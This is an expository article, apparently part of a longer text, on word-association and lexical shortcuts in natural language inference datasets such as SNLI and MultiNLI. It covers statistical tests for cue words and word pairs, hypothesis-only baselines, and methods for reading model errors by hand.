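# Word-association shortcuts in natural language inference

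## Language inference and the word-association shortcut

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise, which is assumed to be true. A reader or a program picks one of three labels. Suppose the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, so the label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true (the dogs could be old, and there could be no stick), so the label is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" can't be true of dogs that are running, so the label is contradiction. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, used these four sentences to instruct the people who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus.

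The usual definitions of the labels are strict. *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel, 2018) uses entailment for a hypothesis that is necessarily true given the premise, contradiction for one that is necessarily false, and neutral for one that may be true. The data follow these definitions more loosely. In SNLI, a race car driver who leaps from a burning car is "escaping danger", which does not follow by logic alone without some knowledge of fires. In practice, the standard for entailment is closer to what a sensible reader would be sure of. This is still much stricter than what a reader would find likely, and a model that relies on word associations can easily miss the difference.

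### How SNLI and MultiNLI came about

Bowman and colleagues took their premises from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs. Around 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Each original caption therefore yielded one hypothesis per label, and the 570,152 pairs are split nearly equally among the labels. The hypotheses average about eight words, compared with fourteen for the premises.

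Captions also eased the problem of deciding whether two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both describe one sinking, but not if there were two boats. Always assuming a single event would be absurd, since a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would then contradict one about somebody's lunch. Because the captions described photographs, workers could assume that both sentences described the same scene. If a caption mentioned a dog lying in the grass, a worker could assume that it was the main subject of the picture and very likely the only dog. Many SNLI contradictions depend on this convention. For example, "A dog is asleep on a rug" contradicts "A cat is asleep on a rug" only if both sentences are about the same animal.

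For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label, and a label with at least three of the five votes became the official one. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, and about 2% never reached a majority. Agreement was weakest on the neutral label. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.60 for neutral, 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. When a model mistakes a neutral pair for an entailment, the individual votes may show that people were split on it too.

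Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) collected a second dataset, MultiNLI, for *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They objected that SNLI's captions describe concrete visible scenes, so matters like time, belief and possibility hardly come up. MultiNLI has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten kinds of American English, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations. As with SNLI, workers wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be, and one that was definitely incorrect for each premise. Researchers still train on SNLI, as in the experiments in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

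### Snow and snowmen, pillows and beds

"A child plays in the snow" leaves open whether "A child builds a snowman" is true. The child could be throwing snowballs. "A man rests his head on a pillow" leaves open whether "A man is in bed", because people also use pillows on sofas and floors. Yet snow brings snowmen to mind, and pillows bring beds to mind. Both pairs are invented illustrations, not findings about any dataset or model. Keeping the hypothesis fixed and rewriting the premise around the same word gives every label in turn:

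| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| A child plays in the snow. | A child builds a snowman. | neutral |
| A child stacks three balls of snow and adds a carrot nose. | A child builds a snowman. | entailment |
| A child sleds down a hill of fresh snow. | A child builds a snowman. | contradiction |
| A man rests his head on a pillow. | A man is in bed. | neutral |
| A man sleeps under a quilt on his mattress, his head on a pillow. | A man is in bed. | entailment |
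| A man in a bus seat rests his head on a pillow. | A man is in bed. | contradiction |

(The two contradictions use the one-scene convention. Over a whole afternoon the child could do both things.)

A model takes an association shortcut when it chooses a label because a premise word and a hypothesis word are associated, regardless of what the two sentences mean. Associated words often occur together or belong to one scene, but neither implies the other. A model that relied only on the association between "snow" and "snowman" would give the same answer to all three snow items and get at most one right. But a correct answer is weaker evidence than a wrong one about whether a model uses the shortcut. In the fifth row, "mattress" and "quilt" are associated with "bed" at least as closely as "pillow" is, so a model could choose the correct label by adding up associations.

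Chan, Amini and El-Assady (2023), in *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?*, found similar real errors in RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, after training it on SNLI. In one example, the premise is that a large group of people, most of them with backpacks, are walking towards something, and the hypothesis is that they are moving toward something that requires a backpack. Nothing in the premise makes backpacks a requirement, so the label is neutral, but the model predicted entailment. Chan and colleagues attribute this to what they call semantic relevance. Many entailed hypotheses in SNLI merely rephrase the premise, so a model might learn to label any two sentences on the same subject as entailment.

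The two sentences in the backpack example also share many words, which could also explain the model's answer. Word overlap is less of a problem in another example from the same study. The premise lists a woman, a man and two children, the hypothesis is "A family", and the model again answered entailment, although the four people may be strangers. Chan and colleagues classify this error as bias, but it follows the same pattern as the pillow and bed example. They found these cases while exploring the data with their own visual tool, so the examples show that such errors happen but not how often.

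### Association is not implication

A model should still consider how words relate, because many correct inferences depend on a single pair of words. Synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa" support an entailment. In *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017), the test for synonyms is whether the hypothesis word could replace the premise word without much change of meaning. Replacing a word with a broader term, such as "dog" with "animal", also supports an entailment. Opposites like "sunrise" and "sunset" exclude each other. Rival members of a category, such as "dog" and "cat" or "red" and "blue", also exclude each other when both sentences describe the same thing.

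Snow and snowman belong to none of these kinds. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) includes instructions for sorting word associations that list "thematic" pairs, words that take part in a common event or scenario, separately from synonyms, antonyms, members of one category and words at different levels of a taxonomy. Pillow and bed are a thematic pair. This variety is a problem for model builders because words in all these kinds of pairs appear near each other in ordinary text, so a measure of how closely two words go together may give antonyms, synonyms and thematic pairs similar scores.

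Direction helps distinguish association from entailment. Snow and snowmen suggest each other, but entailment usually runs one way. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues used the premise "A little girl hugs her brother on a footbridge in a forest", which entails that two siblings are on a bridge. When they swapped "footbridge" and "bridge" between the sentences, the label became neutral, because not every bridge is a footbridge. Synonyms and exclusion do work in both directions, and a contradiction remained a contradiction after they swapped "sunset" and "sunrise". Building an ordinary snowman requires snow, so it is fair to infer snow from a snowman, but the mistake is to infer a snowman from snow. Neither inference holds for pillows and beds, since each can exist without the other.

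Even a sound relation between two words doesn't determine the label by itself. "Elderly" and "aged" are near synonyms, but if an elderly woman is sitting on a bench, "An aged mother sits down" may or may not be true, because the woman may have no children. Negation can also reverse the direction of an inference. If nobody is on the bridge, then nobody is on the footbridge. In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) aligned words across premise and hypothesis in a sample of 65,000 SNLI training pairs. For a group of alignments that includes "a man" with "a person", entailment was the most common label, but it occurred only 45.7% of the time, since the rest of the hypothesis could add or change something. Contradiction was the label in 91.1% of cases for a group of opposed subjects, such as man/woman and dog/cat, and in 92.6% for opposed verbs, such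 as standing/sitting. These last two regularities partly reflect the meanings of the words and partly reflect SNLI alone, and ordinary test accuracy doesn't show how much a model relies on each.

### Word pairs, single words and shared words

Three patterns in the data are easy to confuse with an association shortcut or with one another.

A word-pair cue is an ordered pair of words, the first from the premise and the second from the hypothesis, that together predict a label in a dataset. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues call the label that a pair most often has in the training examples its "polarity". Bowman and colleagues found such cues when they first tested SNLI. A simple classifier trained on just 100 examples gave high weight to "playing" in the premise with "outside" in the hypothesis as a sign of entailment. This rule worked because most of the photographed scenes were outdoors.

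Such a cue is found in a dataset and an association shortcut in a model, so either can exist without the other. Man/woman is a strong cue because the words are opposites. A model can also pick up associations from earlier training on general text, even when the dataset contains no matching cue. Bowman and colleagues suspected this when all their models took "A young girl throws sand toward the ocean" to entail "A girl can't stand the ocean". They presumed, but did not test, that the models associated "throws" with "can't stand".

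A single-word cue predicts a label on its own. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that "sleeping" occurs with the contradiction label in 84% of its SNLI occurrences, and "couch" in 81%. Any premise word that often appears with "couch" will therefore seem to form a contradiction pair with it, even if the premise word adds no predictive information. A pair is interesting only to the extent that it predicts the label better than its words do separately.

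*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) lists "bed" among the 50 words most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI, alongside "sleeping", "couch" and "indoors". Given the pillow premise and the hypothesis "A man is in bed", a model that relied on "bed" alone would lean towards contradiction, while one that treated related words as a sign of entailment would lean towards entailment. The direction of an error therefore helps show which shortcut a model used, and a wrong answer of contradiction on this item would be poor evidence that "pillow" influenced the answer.

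Lexical overlap is the share of words that premise and hypothesis have in common. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others. A model that relied on overlap would struggle with a pair that Bowman and colleagues tried, "A woman prepares ingredients for a bowl of soup" followed by "A soup bowl prepares a woman". Every model they tested got it wrong. That pair rearranges the same words, whereas word association links different words, such as "pillow" and "bed", which a count of shared words would miss.

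### From a caption to a regular pair

Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the regularities come from habits that helped workers write quickly, since they had to write three sentences for each caption. For the true sentence, it is easy to replace "guitar" with "instrument" or "beach" with "outdoors". For the false one, "sleeping" contradicts nearly any activity, and a dog can easily be changed to a cat. For the sentence that might be true, workers often added an adjective or a purpose. The instructions probably encouraged these habits, since the sample answer for entailment contained both "animals" and "outdoors", two words that became typical of entailed hypotheses. The resulting patterns were strong enough for a classifier given only the hypothesis to label 67% of SNLI correctly. Gururangan and colleagues inferred the habits from the finished sentences, without watching anyone write,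 so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

The same reasoning extends from single words to pairs. If thousands of captions mention dogs and many workers think of a cat first, dog/cat becomes a regular pair under contradiction. On this account, workers asked for something that might be true of a child in the snow would mention a snowman fairly often, and those hypotheses would be correctly labelled neutral. In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) similarly argue that asking workers to invent hypotheses makes a dataset prone to amplify stereotypes about people, because stereotypes also come to mind easily.

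A model that learned "snow, then snowman, means neutral" would be right about the child playing in the snow and wrong about the child stacking snowballs, but this error might not lower its score on ordinary SNLI-style test data. A model that instead treats relatedness as entailment, as Chan and colleagues suspect RoBERTa-large does, would get the first case wrong and the second right. A claim that a model has an association shortcut therefore needs to specify which label the association triggers.

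Having a language model write the hypotheses doesn't remove the problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* reports that contradictions written by language models also contain negation words, and often mention an action that cannot happen at the same time as the one in the premise. "Someone" and "catch" are among the words that indicate that a hypothesis written by Llama, Meta's language model, is neutral, and both appear in the neutral example in its prompt.

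## Counting which words and word pairs predict the label

Counting words is the easiest way to look for cues because it needs only a training set and no model. The first step is to count, for each word in the hypotheses, how many examples under each label contain it. Premise words are worth counting separately, but in SNLI they reveal little by themselves. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* that each premise comes with roughly one hypothesis per label, so a premise word appears about equally often under all three.

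### Single words

A common measure of how strongly a word goes with a label is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label is the log of a ratio: the label's share among examples with the word, divided by its share in the whole dataset. PMI is zero if the label is equally common with and without the word. If a third of all examples are neutral, but 60% of those with a certain word are, the PMI is log 1.8, or about 0.59 with natural logarithms.

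PMI doesn't account for how often a word occurs, so a word that appears only once gets the highest possible score for its label. Gururangan and colleagues corrected for this by adding 100 to the raw counts, which pulls the scores of rare words towards zero. Other researchers set a minimum count. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, listed only words that occurred at least five times, while Tan and colleagues, who counted two-word phrases, required more than 200 occurrences. All these numbers are somewhat arbitrary.

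Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, used a statistical test instead, which takes both the label's share and the number of occurrences into account:

z = (p − 1/3) / √( (1/3)(2/3) / n )

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and 1/3 is the expected share if the word and label were unrelated. The denominator is the standard error, which is roughly the gap between p and 1/3 that chance alone would produce. A z of 3 means the gap is three times that size.

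The two measures can rank words in opposite orders. A hypothetical word that occurs 20 times, 16 of them in contradictions, has a PMI of 0.88 and a z of 4.4. Another that occurs 10,000 times, 3,700 of them in contradictions, has a PMI of only 0.10 but a z of 7.8. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI at a significance level of 0.01 with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. That puts the cut-off at a z of about 5, so only the second word would pass. Their results include many frequent words that are only slightly more common with one label than with the others. "For" and "to" have the two highest z-scores for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment.

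Testing against 1/3 assumes that no single word ought to predict the label. Gardner and colleagues call a task with this property a competency problem. Their argument is that meaning comes from how words combine, so a competent reader would never choose a label from "cat" or "sleeping" alone. (If a dataset's labels are unbalanced, its own label rates should replace the 1/3. In SICK, an older inference dataset, one label covers 57% of the test examples.)

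They also show why collecting more data doesn't help. In their simplified model, there are two labels, and a writer thinks up examples at random. When an example contains a certain word and has the first label, the writer discards it with probability r. The writer keeps every example with the second label, so the word has that label in 1/(2 − r) of the remaining examples that contain it, or two thirds if r is one half. More examples from the same writer don't change that share but do shrink its standard error, so more words pass the test in larger datasets.

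### Word pairs

Counting pairs involves dropping very common words such as "the" and recording every combination of a premise word and a hypothesis word once per example. Pairs of identical words go in a separate count of lexical overlap. The same formula then applies to each pair, with n as the number of examples that contain it.

Suppose "snow" in the premise and "snowman" in the hypothesis occur together in 60 examples, 36 of them neutral. (The snow, pillow and bed counts in this section are invented.) Then p is 0.60, the standard error is 0.061, and z is about 4.4. Suppose "pillow" and "bed" occur together in 6 examples, 4 of them neutral. Then p is higher, at 0.67, but the standard error is 0.192 and z is only about 1.7. PMI without smoothing would rank the pillow pair first, with a score of 0.69 compared with 0.59 for the snow pair.

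Even a z of 1.7 overstates the evidence that the pillow pair predicts the label. The z formula uses an approximation that holds for large n, as Gardner and colleagues note, and six examples are too few. According to a standard table, chance would produce a z this high about 4% of the time, but the exact binomial calculation gives 10%.

Most word pairs are too rare for counts to reliably show whether they predict the label. SNLI has about 550,000 training examples. If one word occurs in one of every thousand premises and another in one of every thousand hypotheses, we would expect them to occur together by chance in 0.55 examples. Even if their association made this ten times as frequent, there would be only five or six examples to judge by. This makes association shortcuts hard to find, because words like "pillow" and "snowman" are far less common than "man" or "outside".

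The number of pairs causes a second problem. With 2,000 words on each side there are 4 million possible pairs, and if all of them were common enough to test, about 40,000 would pass a significance level of 0.01 by chance. The Bonferroni correction lowers the level to 0.01 divided by 4 million, which requires a z of about 5.8 (or 6.0 if all three labels count as separate tests). The snow pair fails with a z of 4.4, and would need 42 neutral examples out of 60 to pass. A z of 4.4 could be due to chance, because if all 4 million pairs occurred 60 times and none had any connection with neutral, about 80 of them would still have 36 or more neutral examples. A pair that has the same label every time has a z of √(2n), so it needs about 18 examples to pass.

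Running fewer tests helps. If a researcher writes down 20 suspected pairs before looking at any counts, each pair needs a z of only about 3.3, which the snow pair easily exceeds. A researcher can also search for candidates in one half of the dataset and test them in the other half. Treating related words such as "pillow", "quilt" and "mattress" as one item produces larger counts, though a strong result for the group may come from just one of the words.

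The test also assumes that examples are independent, which isn't quite true of SNLI. SNLI's source has about five captions per photograph, so 60 examples could come from a dozen photographs, and a single worker may have written many of them. Counting distinct photographs as well as examples is a simple safeguard.

### What "pillow" adds to "bed"

A pair can get a high z just because its hypothesis word is a cue. For example, "bed" is on the list of contradiction words in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*. Comparing the contradiction rate for "pillow" and "bed" with the rate in other examples that have "bed" in the hypothesis, instead of with 1/3, shows whether "pillow" adds anything. The table gives two invented versions of a dataset, with the same background rate for "bed" in both.

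| Examples with "bed" in the hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "pillow" in the premise (1,000 examples) | 150 | 250 | 600 |
| "Pillow" in the premise, version A (50 examples) | 8 | 12 | 30 |
| "Pillow" in the premise, version B (50 examples) | 25 | 15 | 10 |

In version A, 60% of the pillow examples are contradictions, the same rate as in examples with "bed" but no "pillow". The word pair therefore predicts the label no better than "bed" alone, and its z against that 60% rate is zero. Testing the pair against 1/3 instead gives a z of 4.0, which would wrongly suggest a word-pair cue.

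In version B, by contrast, the standard test would miss that the premise word changes the likely label. Half of the pillow examples are entailments, which gives an unremarkable z of 2.5 when tested against 1/3. But only 15% of the other "bed" examples are entailments, and against that rate z is 6.9, or about 6.5 after allowing for the uncertainty in the 15%. In datasets without one hypothesis per label for each premise, the premise word needs the same check.

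A pair that passes may still be legitimate. The competency assumption is plausible for single words but can't hold for all pairs, since "dog" and "animal" ought to favour entailment. Gardner and colleagues found a similar problem when they counted verb–preposition pairs in another task, deciding whether a prepositional phrase attaches to a verb or a noun. "Have" with "of" got an extreme score because "of" almost never attaches to "have" in modern English. Someone therefore has to read the pairs that pass and set aside those whose meanings explain the label.

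A high PMI between a premise word and a hypothesis word within one label doesn't by itself show that the pair predicts that label. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, which studies social stereotypes as well as label cues, reports this PMI for gender words in the premise, computed separately for each label. In the hypotheses that GPT-4 wrote, "ladies" is among the top five partners of "women" under all three labels, so the association alone doesn't favour any of them. PMI is also unreliable for rare pairs, and the study included pairs that co-occurred as few as three times. In SNLI's contradictions, the top five partners of "man" were "gas", "scooter", "wife", "sings" and "wears", and none of these associations was significant at the 0.01 level in a test of independence.

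### Classifiers that see only the hypothesis

A hypothesis-only baseline combines many weak cues into one score. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses words and two-word phrases, on hypotheses alone. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI. On MultiNLI, it reached 53.9% on the matched test set, which has the same genres as the training data, and 52.3% on the mismatched set, which has different ones. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

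Poliak and colleagues did the same with a neural network on ten datasets in 2018. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI's development sets, and on six of the ten datasets it beat always guessing the most common label. On one of them, a set of questions about the participants in an event, it beat the best published system that used both sentences. The cues are still present in SNLI, where a hypothesis-only model scored 61.6% in the product-of-experts experiments mentioned earlier.

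Grammar and length can also contribute to such scores. Poliak and colleagues found few frequent cue words in FrameNet Plus, a dataset whose builders had replaced words with paraphrases, yet their classifier beat the baseline by a few points. When they read 200 of the dataset's sentences, the reason seemed to be grammar. Of 50 hypotheses that the classifier correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of another 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed. For length, Gururangan and colleagues report that half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailed.

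Some correct guesses made without the premise are reasonable. For example, "Experts were sentient" is likely to be true under any premise, because experts are people. Poliak and colleagues distinguish such cases from dataset quirks, but they still want to know which examples a classifier can answer without the premise.

The main limitation of a hypothesis-only classifier for finding association shortcuts is that it isn't given the premise, so it can't detect cues that pair a premise word with a hypothesis word. A high score is evidence about single-word cues, but the classifier could score just 33% on a dataset full of pairs, such as snow and snowman, that predict a label.

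### Hypotheses written by language models

*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) repeated the exercise on hypotheses written by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The models received essentially the same instructions as SNLI's crowd workers and wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. BERT, a 2018 language model, then learned to predict labels from the hypotheses alone. It scored 72% on SNLI and between 86% and 96% on the model-written sets.

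The words that predict the label are far more frequent than those in SNLI. For each set of 133,629 training pairs, the table gives the most frequent word that had the same label at least 80% of the time, along with that label's share and the word's number of occurrences.

| Writer of the hypotheses | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | Humans (95%, 128) | tall (85%, 418) | sleeping (84%, 1,747) |
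| GPT-4 | person (85%, 11,764) | to (85%, 7,087) | swimming (92%, 16,281) |
| Llama 2 | person (81%, 22,264) | Someone (100%, 4,092) | celebrity (92%, 2,359) |
| Mistral 7B | There (99%, 16,707) | be (97%, 5,154) | The (81%, 38,491) |

The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's set. Like "sleeping", it contradicts nearly any caption of people doing something on dry land. A simple classifier using only the ten most informative words exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the model-written sets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

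Wrong labels don't seem to explain this, at least for GPT-4. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each set and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. Agreement was lower for Llama (89.7%) and Mistral (83.7%). So a dataset can have accurate labels and very strong cues, and checking labels by hand won't expose the cues. The study used one prompt and three models from 2023, so its percentages may not hold for newer models or for prompts that ask for variety. It also didn't measure how much the cues harm a model trained on both sentences.

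### From a cue in the data to a model's answer

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that NLI models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. They split the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap is large, but 72.7% is far above chance on examples that the classifier got wrong from the hypothesis alone, so the model was very probably using the premise there.

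Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) gave the fullest reply in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They trained RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of RoBERTa-large, once on hypotheses alone (70% accuracy on SNLI) and once on both sentences (91%). They chose 300 SNLI test examples that the hypothesis-only version or a bag-of-words classifier had labelled correctly. For each, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, an ox carries her through the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

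A model that ignored the premise would score zero on the rewritten examples whose originals it had right, because it would repeat its old answers, which are now wrong. The full model got 73% right overall. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that hypothesis-only baselines are "agnostic warning signs", meaning that they show a model could ignore the premise but not that it does.

Accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% where a neutral example became an entailment. With 50 examples of each kind, this drop is too large to be sampling error, but its cause is uncertain. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI often add a detail, such as a purpose, and the model may have kept predicting neutral from such details even after the new premise supplied them.

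Other evidence also suggests that models use the premise but don't fully escape the cues:

- For words strongly tied to contradiction in SNLI, *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019) found that an ordinary model's predictions were generally less lopsided than the data.
- Tan and colleagues gave each hypothesis a premise from another example. Without hypothesis cues, accuracy should have dropped to about 33%. A strong model of the time dropped from 88% to 40.5%, and a weaker one only from 70% to 50%.
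- Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI-trained model single words as input. Compared with words that had the lowest z-scores for a label, those with the highest raised that label's predicted probability by 8 to 15 percentage points. They caution that one-word inputs are very unnatural.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), a follow-up to Srikanth and Rudinger's work, reports that models trained on full inputs may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. Determining whether a particular model relies on them therefore requires testing that model.

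Srikanth and Rudinger's result also doesn't rule out the association shortcut, because a model could use the premise only for its word associations. The Sahara premise entails the desert hypothesis, but "Sahara" and "desert" are closely associated, so a model relying on that association would switch its prediction to entailment too. The bag-of-words classifier scored only 16% on the rewritten examples, but it adds up evidence from separate words and phrases, so its low score doesn't rule out a model that matches premise words with hypothesis words.

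## Reading a model's examples and errors by hand

Word-pair counts describe a dataset rather than a model, and most pairs are too rare for their counts to be informative. Reading a model's examples and errors by hand can help with both problems. A person recognises that "pillow" and "bed" belong to one scene even if the pair occurs only once. But people also see patterns where there are none, so readers need a procedure. They choose which examples to look at, group them by a suspected pattern, write the pattern as a rule, and then look for examples that break the rule.

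Grouping errors is hard because one error can fit several groups. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) includes a hand-made list of an NLI model's errors. One group contains hypotheses that share so much wording with the premise that the model rates them as entailed even when they are meaningless. Another contains expected events that the model treats as real. In one example from that group, a man anticipated cold weather on his trip. If a model concludes from this that the weather was cold, the example alone doesn't show whether it ignored "anticipated" or matched the repeated words.

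A rule describing a model's errors has to be specific enough that new examples could disprove it. Suppose a model answered entailment for the pillow premise with "A man is in bed" and for the snow premise with "A child builds a snowman". A reader might write the rule "When the two sentences contain different words from one scene, the model answers entailment, whatever the correct label". New examples can test that rule, whereas "The model is confused by related words" would fit almost any error. The specific rule predicts entailment for the child sledding down a hill of fresh snow, where the correct label is contradiction. If the model gets that example right, the rule is too broad, and the reader might limit it to hypotheses that don't conflict with the premise. Each added condition needs testing on new examples, since a rule with enough conditions will fit any set of errors.

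The search for exceptions should include examples the model answered correctly. It should also include errors of the same kind that contain no associated words, because these suggest a different cause.

### Choosing which examples to read

A random sample of errors is the simplest choice, and the only one here that shows how common a pattern is among all errors. If 30 of 100 random errors fit the rule, the true share is probably between 21% and 39%. But many random errors have nothing to do with word association.

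Confident errors, where the model gives a wrong label a high probability, are quicker to learn from, since a strong shortcut should make a model confident. But if the dataset mislabels an example, a confident correct answer also looks like a confident error.

Two other methods use the training examples. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded the probability that a model gave to each example's label after every epoch, or pass through the training data. They then calculated two numbers for each example:

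confidence = (1/E) × Σ pₑ

variability = √( (1/E) × Σ (pₑ − confidence)² )

Here E is the number of epochs and pₑ is the probability the model gives the dataset's label after epoch e. Suppose that over six epochs these probabilities for one example are 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. Its confidence is 0.50 and its variability is 0.28, which is high, so it counts as ambiguous for this model. An example that stays between 0.05 and 0.10 has low confidence and low variability, so it counts as hard to learn. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, and most of SNLI was easy for RoBERTa-large.

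Such a map is useful for finding exceptions to a shortcut, because if the shortcut works for most of the training data, the examples where it fails should mostly be ambiguous or hard to learn. The main problem is that many hard-to-learn examples have wrong labels. WinoGrande, a commonsense dataset with rigorously checked labels, had far fewer hard-to-learn examples than SNLI, and Swayamdipta and colleagues suggest the checking as one explanation. An example can also fall in a different region of the map when another model is trained on the same data.

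A memorisation score measures how much the model's answer to a training example depends on having trained on that same example. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, estimated it without retraining the model each time:

score = −∇P(y|x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

L is the model's loss on the example, and its gradient ∇L measures how that loss changes with the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts ∇L into an estimate of how the parameters would move if the example counted slightly less in training. ∇P converts that movement into a change in the probability of the example's own label, y. The score is high if that probability would fall sharply.

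They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 10,000 SNLI examples, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label. In the entailment example with the highest score, a man plays a keyboard in the premise and the piano in the hypothesis. "Keyboard" and "piano" occurred together only twice in the training data. Another of the top three paired "iPod" with "mp3 player", which did so once. These pairs aren't examples of the association shortcut, because they support an entailment. A strict reader might object that an electronic keyboard isn't a piano. The pairs suggest that the model had too few examples to learn a general connection between the words and had to memorise the answers.

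The top three examples without entailment are more relevant to the shortcut. In one, a man plays "a unique instrument" and the hypothesis says he is playing a guitar. In another, a boy carries a surfboard along the shore and the hypothesis puts him on the boardwalk. In the third, the hypothesis puts a cyclist on a street that the premise doesn't mention. Each hypothesis is plausible given its premise but doesn't follow from it. A model that had learned to treat associated words as a sign of entailment would have to memorise exceptions like these. However, Zheng and Jiang point to simpler features, namely that the hypotheses are much shorter than their premises and contain no obvious contradiction. Three examples are too few to show which explanation is right. Zheng and Jiang also divided the scores among individual words, but they found the results hard to interpret for NLI.

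### Nearest neighbours, colours and "not"

A model such as BERT converts each sentence pair into a vector, a list of numbers, and uses it to choose a label. If the model mislabels a test example, the training examples with the closest vectors may show what it learned. Rajani, Krause and colleagues tried this with a BERT model trained on just 1,666 SNLI examples in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020).

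In one test pair, a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumps into the air, and the hypothesis is that his feet are not touching the ground. The correct label is entailment, but the model predicted contradiction. The pair's four nearest training examples were all contradictions that mentioned colours, as in a purple dress and black boots. Rajani and colleagues suspected that the model had linked colour words to contradiction. They checked this with LIME, which alters the input to estimate how much each word affects the prediction, and LIME rated the colour words as important.

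They then trained BERT on 8,330 examples, including both the original ones and counterfactual examples that crowd workers had made by changing the originals as little as possible. The model now labelled the example of the jumping man correctly, and LIME no longer highlighted the colours. The four nearest neighbours were now all entailments with a negated hypothesis, such as "The boys are not dancing" for two boys playing ball in an alley.

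But the new training data also introduced a link between "not" and contradiction. The first model had correctly labelled as neutral the hypothesis that one man is dressed up for a night out while the other is not, but the retrained model called it a contradiction. All four of its new neighbours contained "not". Three were contradictions, and the fourth looks like a contradiction mislabelled as an entailment. LIME also gave "not" the most weight.

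The evidence is better for the "not" link than for the colour link. Rajani and colleagues found that accuracy on all entailments containing negation was 10% lower after training on the counterfactual examples. They also report that the frequency of "not" rose from about 37% to 60%, although frequency alone doesn't show which label a word is associated with. The link is only a tendency, because the retrained model correctly answered entailment for the jumping man example, whose hypothesis also contains "not".

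They give no such measurement for colours across a group of examples. Colour words are common in photo captions, so four neighbours that mention them could be a coincidence. The LIME result makes that less likely, but only for the example it was applied to. The second training set was also five times as large, so the extra data may have helped the model for reasons unrelated to colour.

When Rajani and colleagues removed the 10% of training examples that appeared most often as neighbours and retrained the model, accuracy fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed random examples. This shows that the frequent neighbours influenced the model, but a reader still has to guess which of their features mattered.

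Neighbours can also help a reader find bad labels before looking for patterns. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of the 1,666 examples, then flagged those where the model's prediction disagreed with the nearest neighbour's label. This caught 73% of the planted errors, and 84% of the flagged examples were mislabelled.

### Counterexamples already in SNLI

Chan and colleagues, whose backpack example came up earlier, combined neighbours with a data map. They searched SNLI for examples that already break a pattern, which they call data-constrained counterfactuals. Such an example has to meet two conditions:

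- The training set contains similar examples with a different label. Similarity here means that RoBERTa-large, trained on SNLI, gives the examples vectors that point in nearly the same direction.
- The example is ambiguous or hard to learn on the model's data map, which they built from six saved versions of the model, one per epoch.

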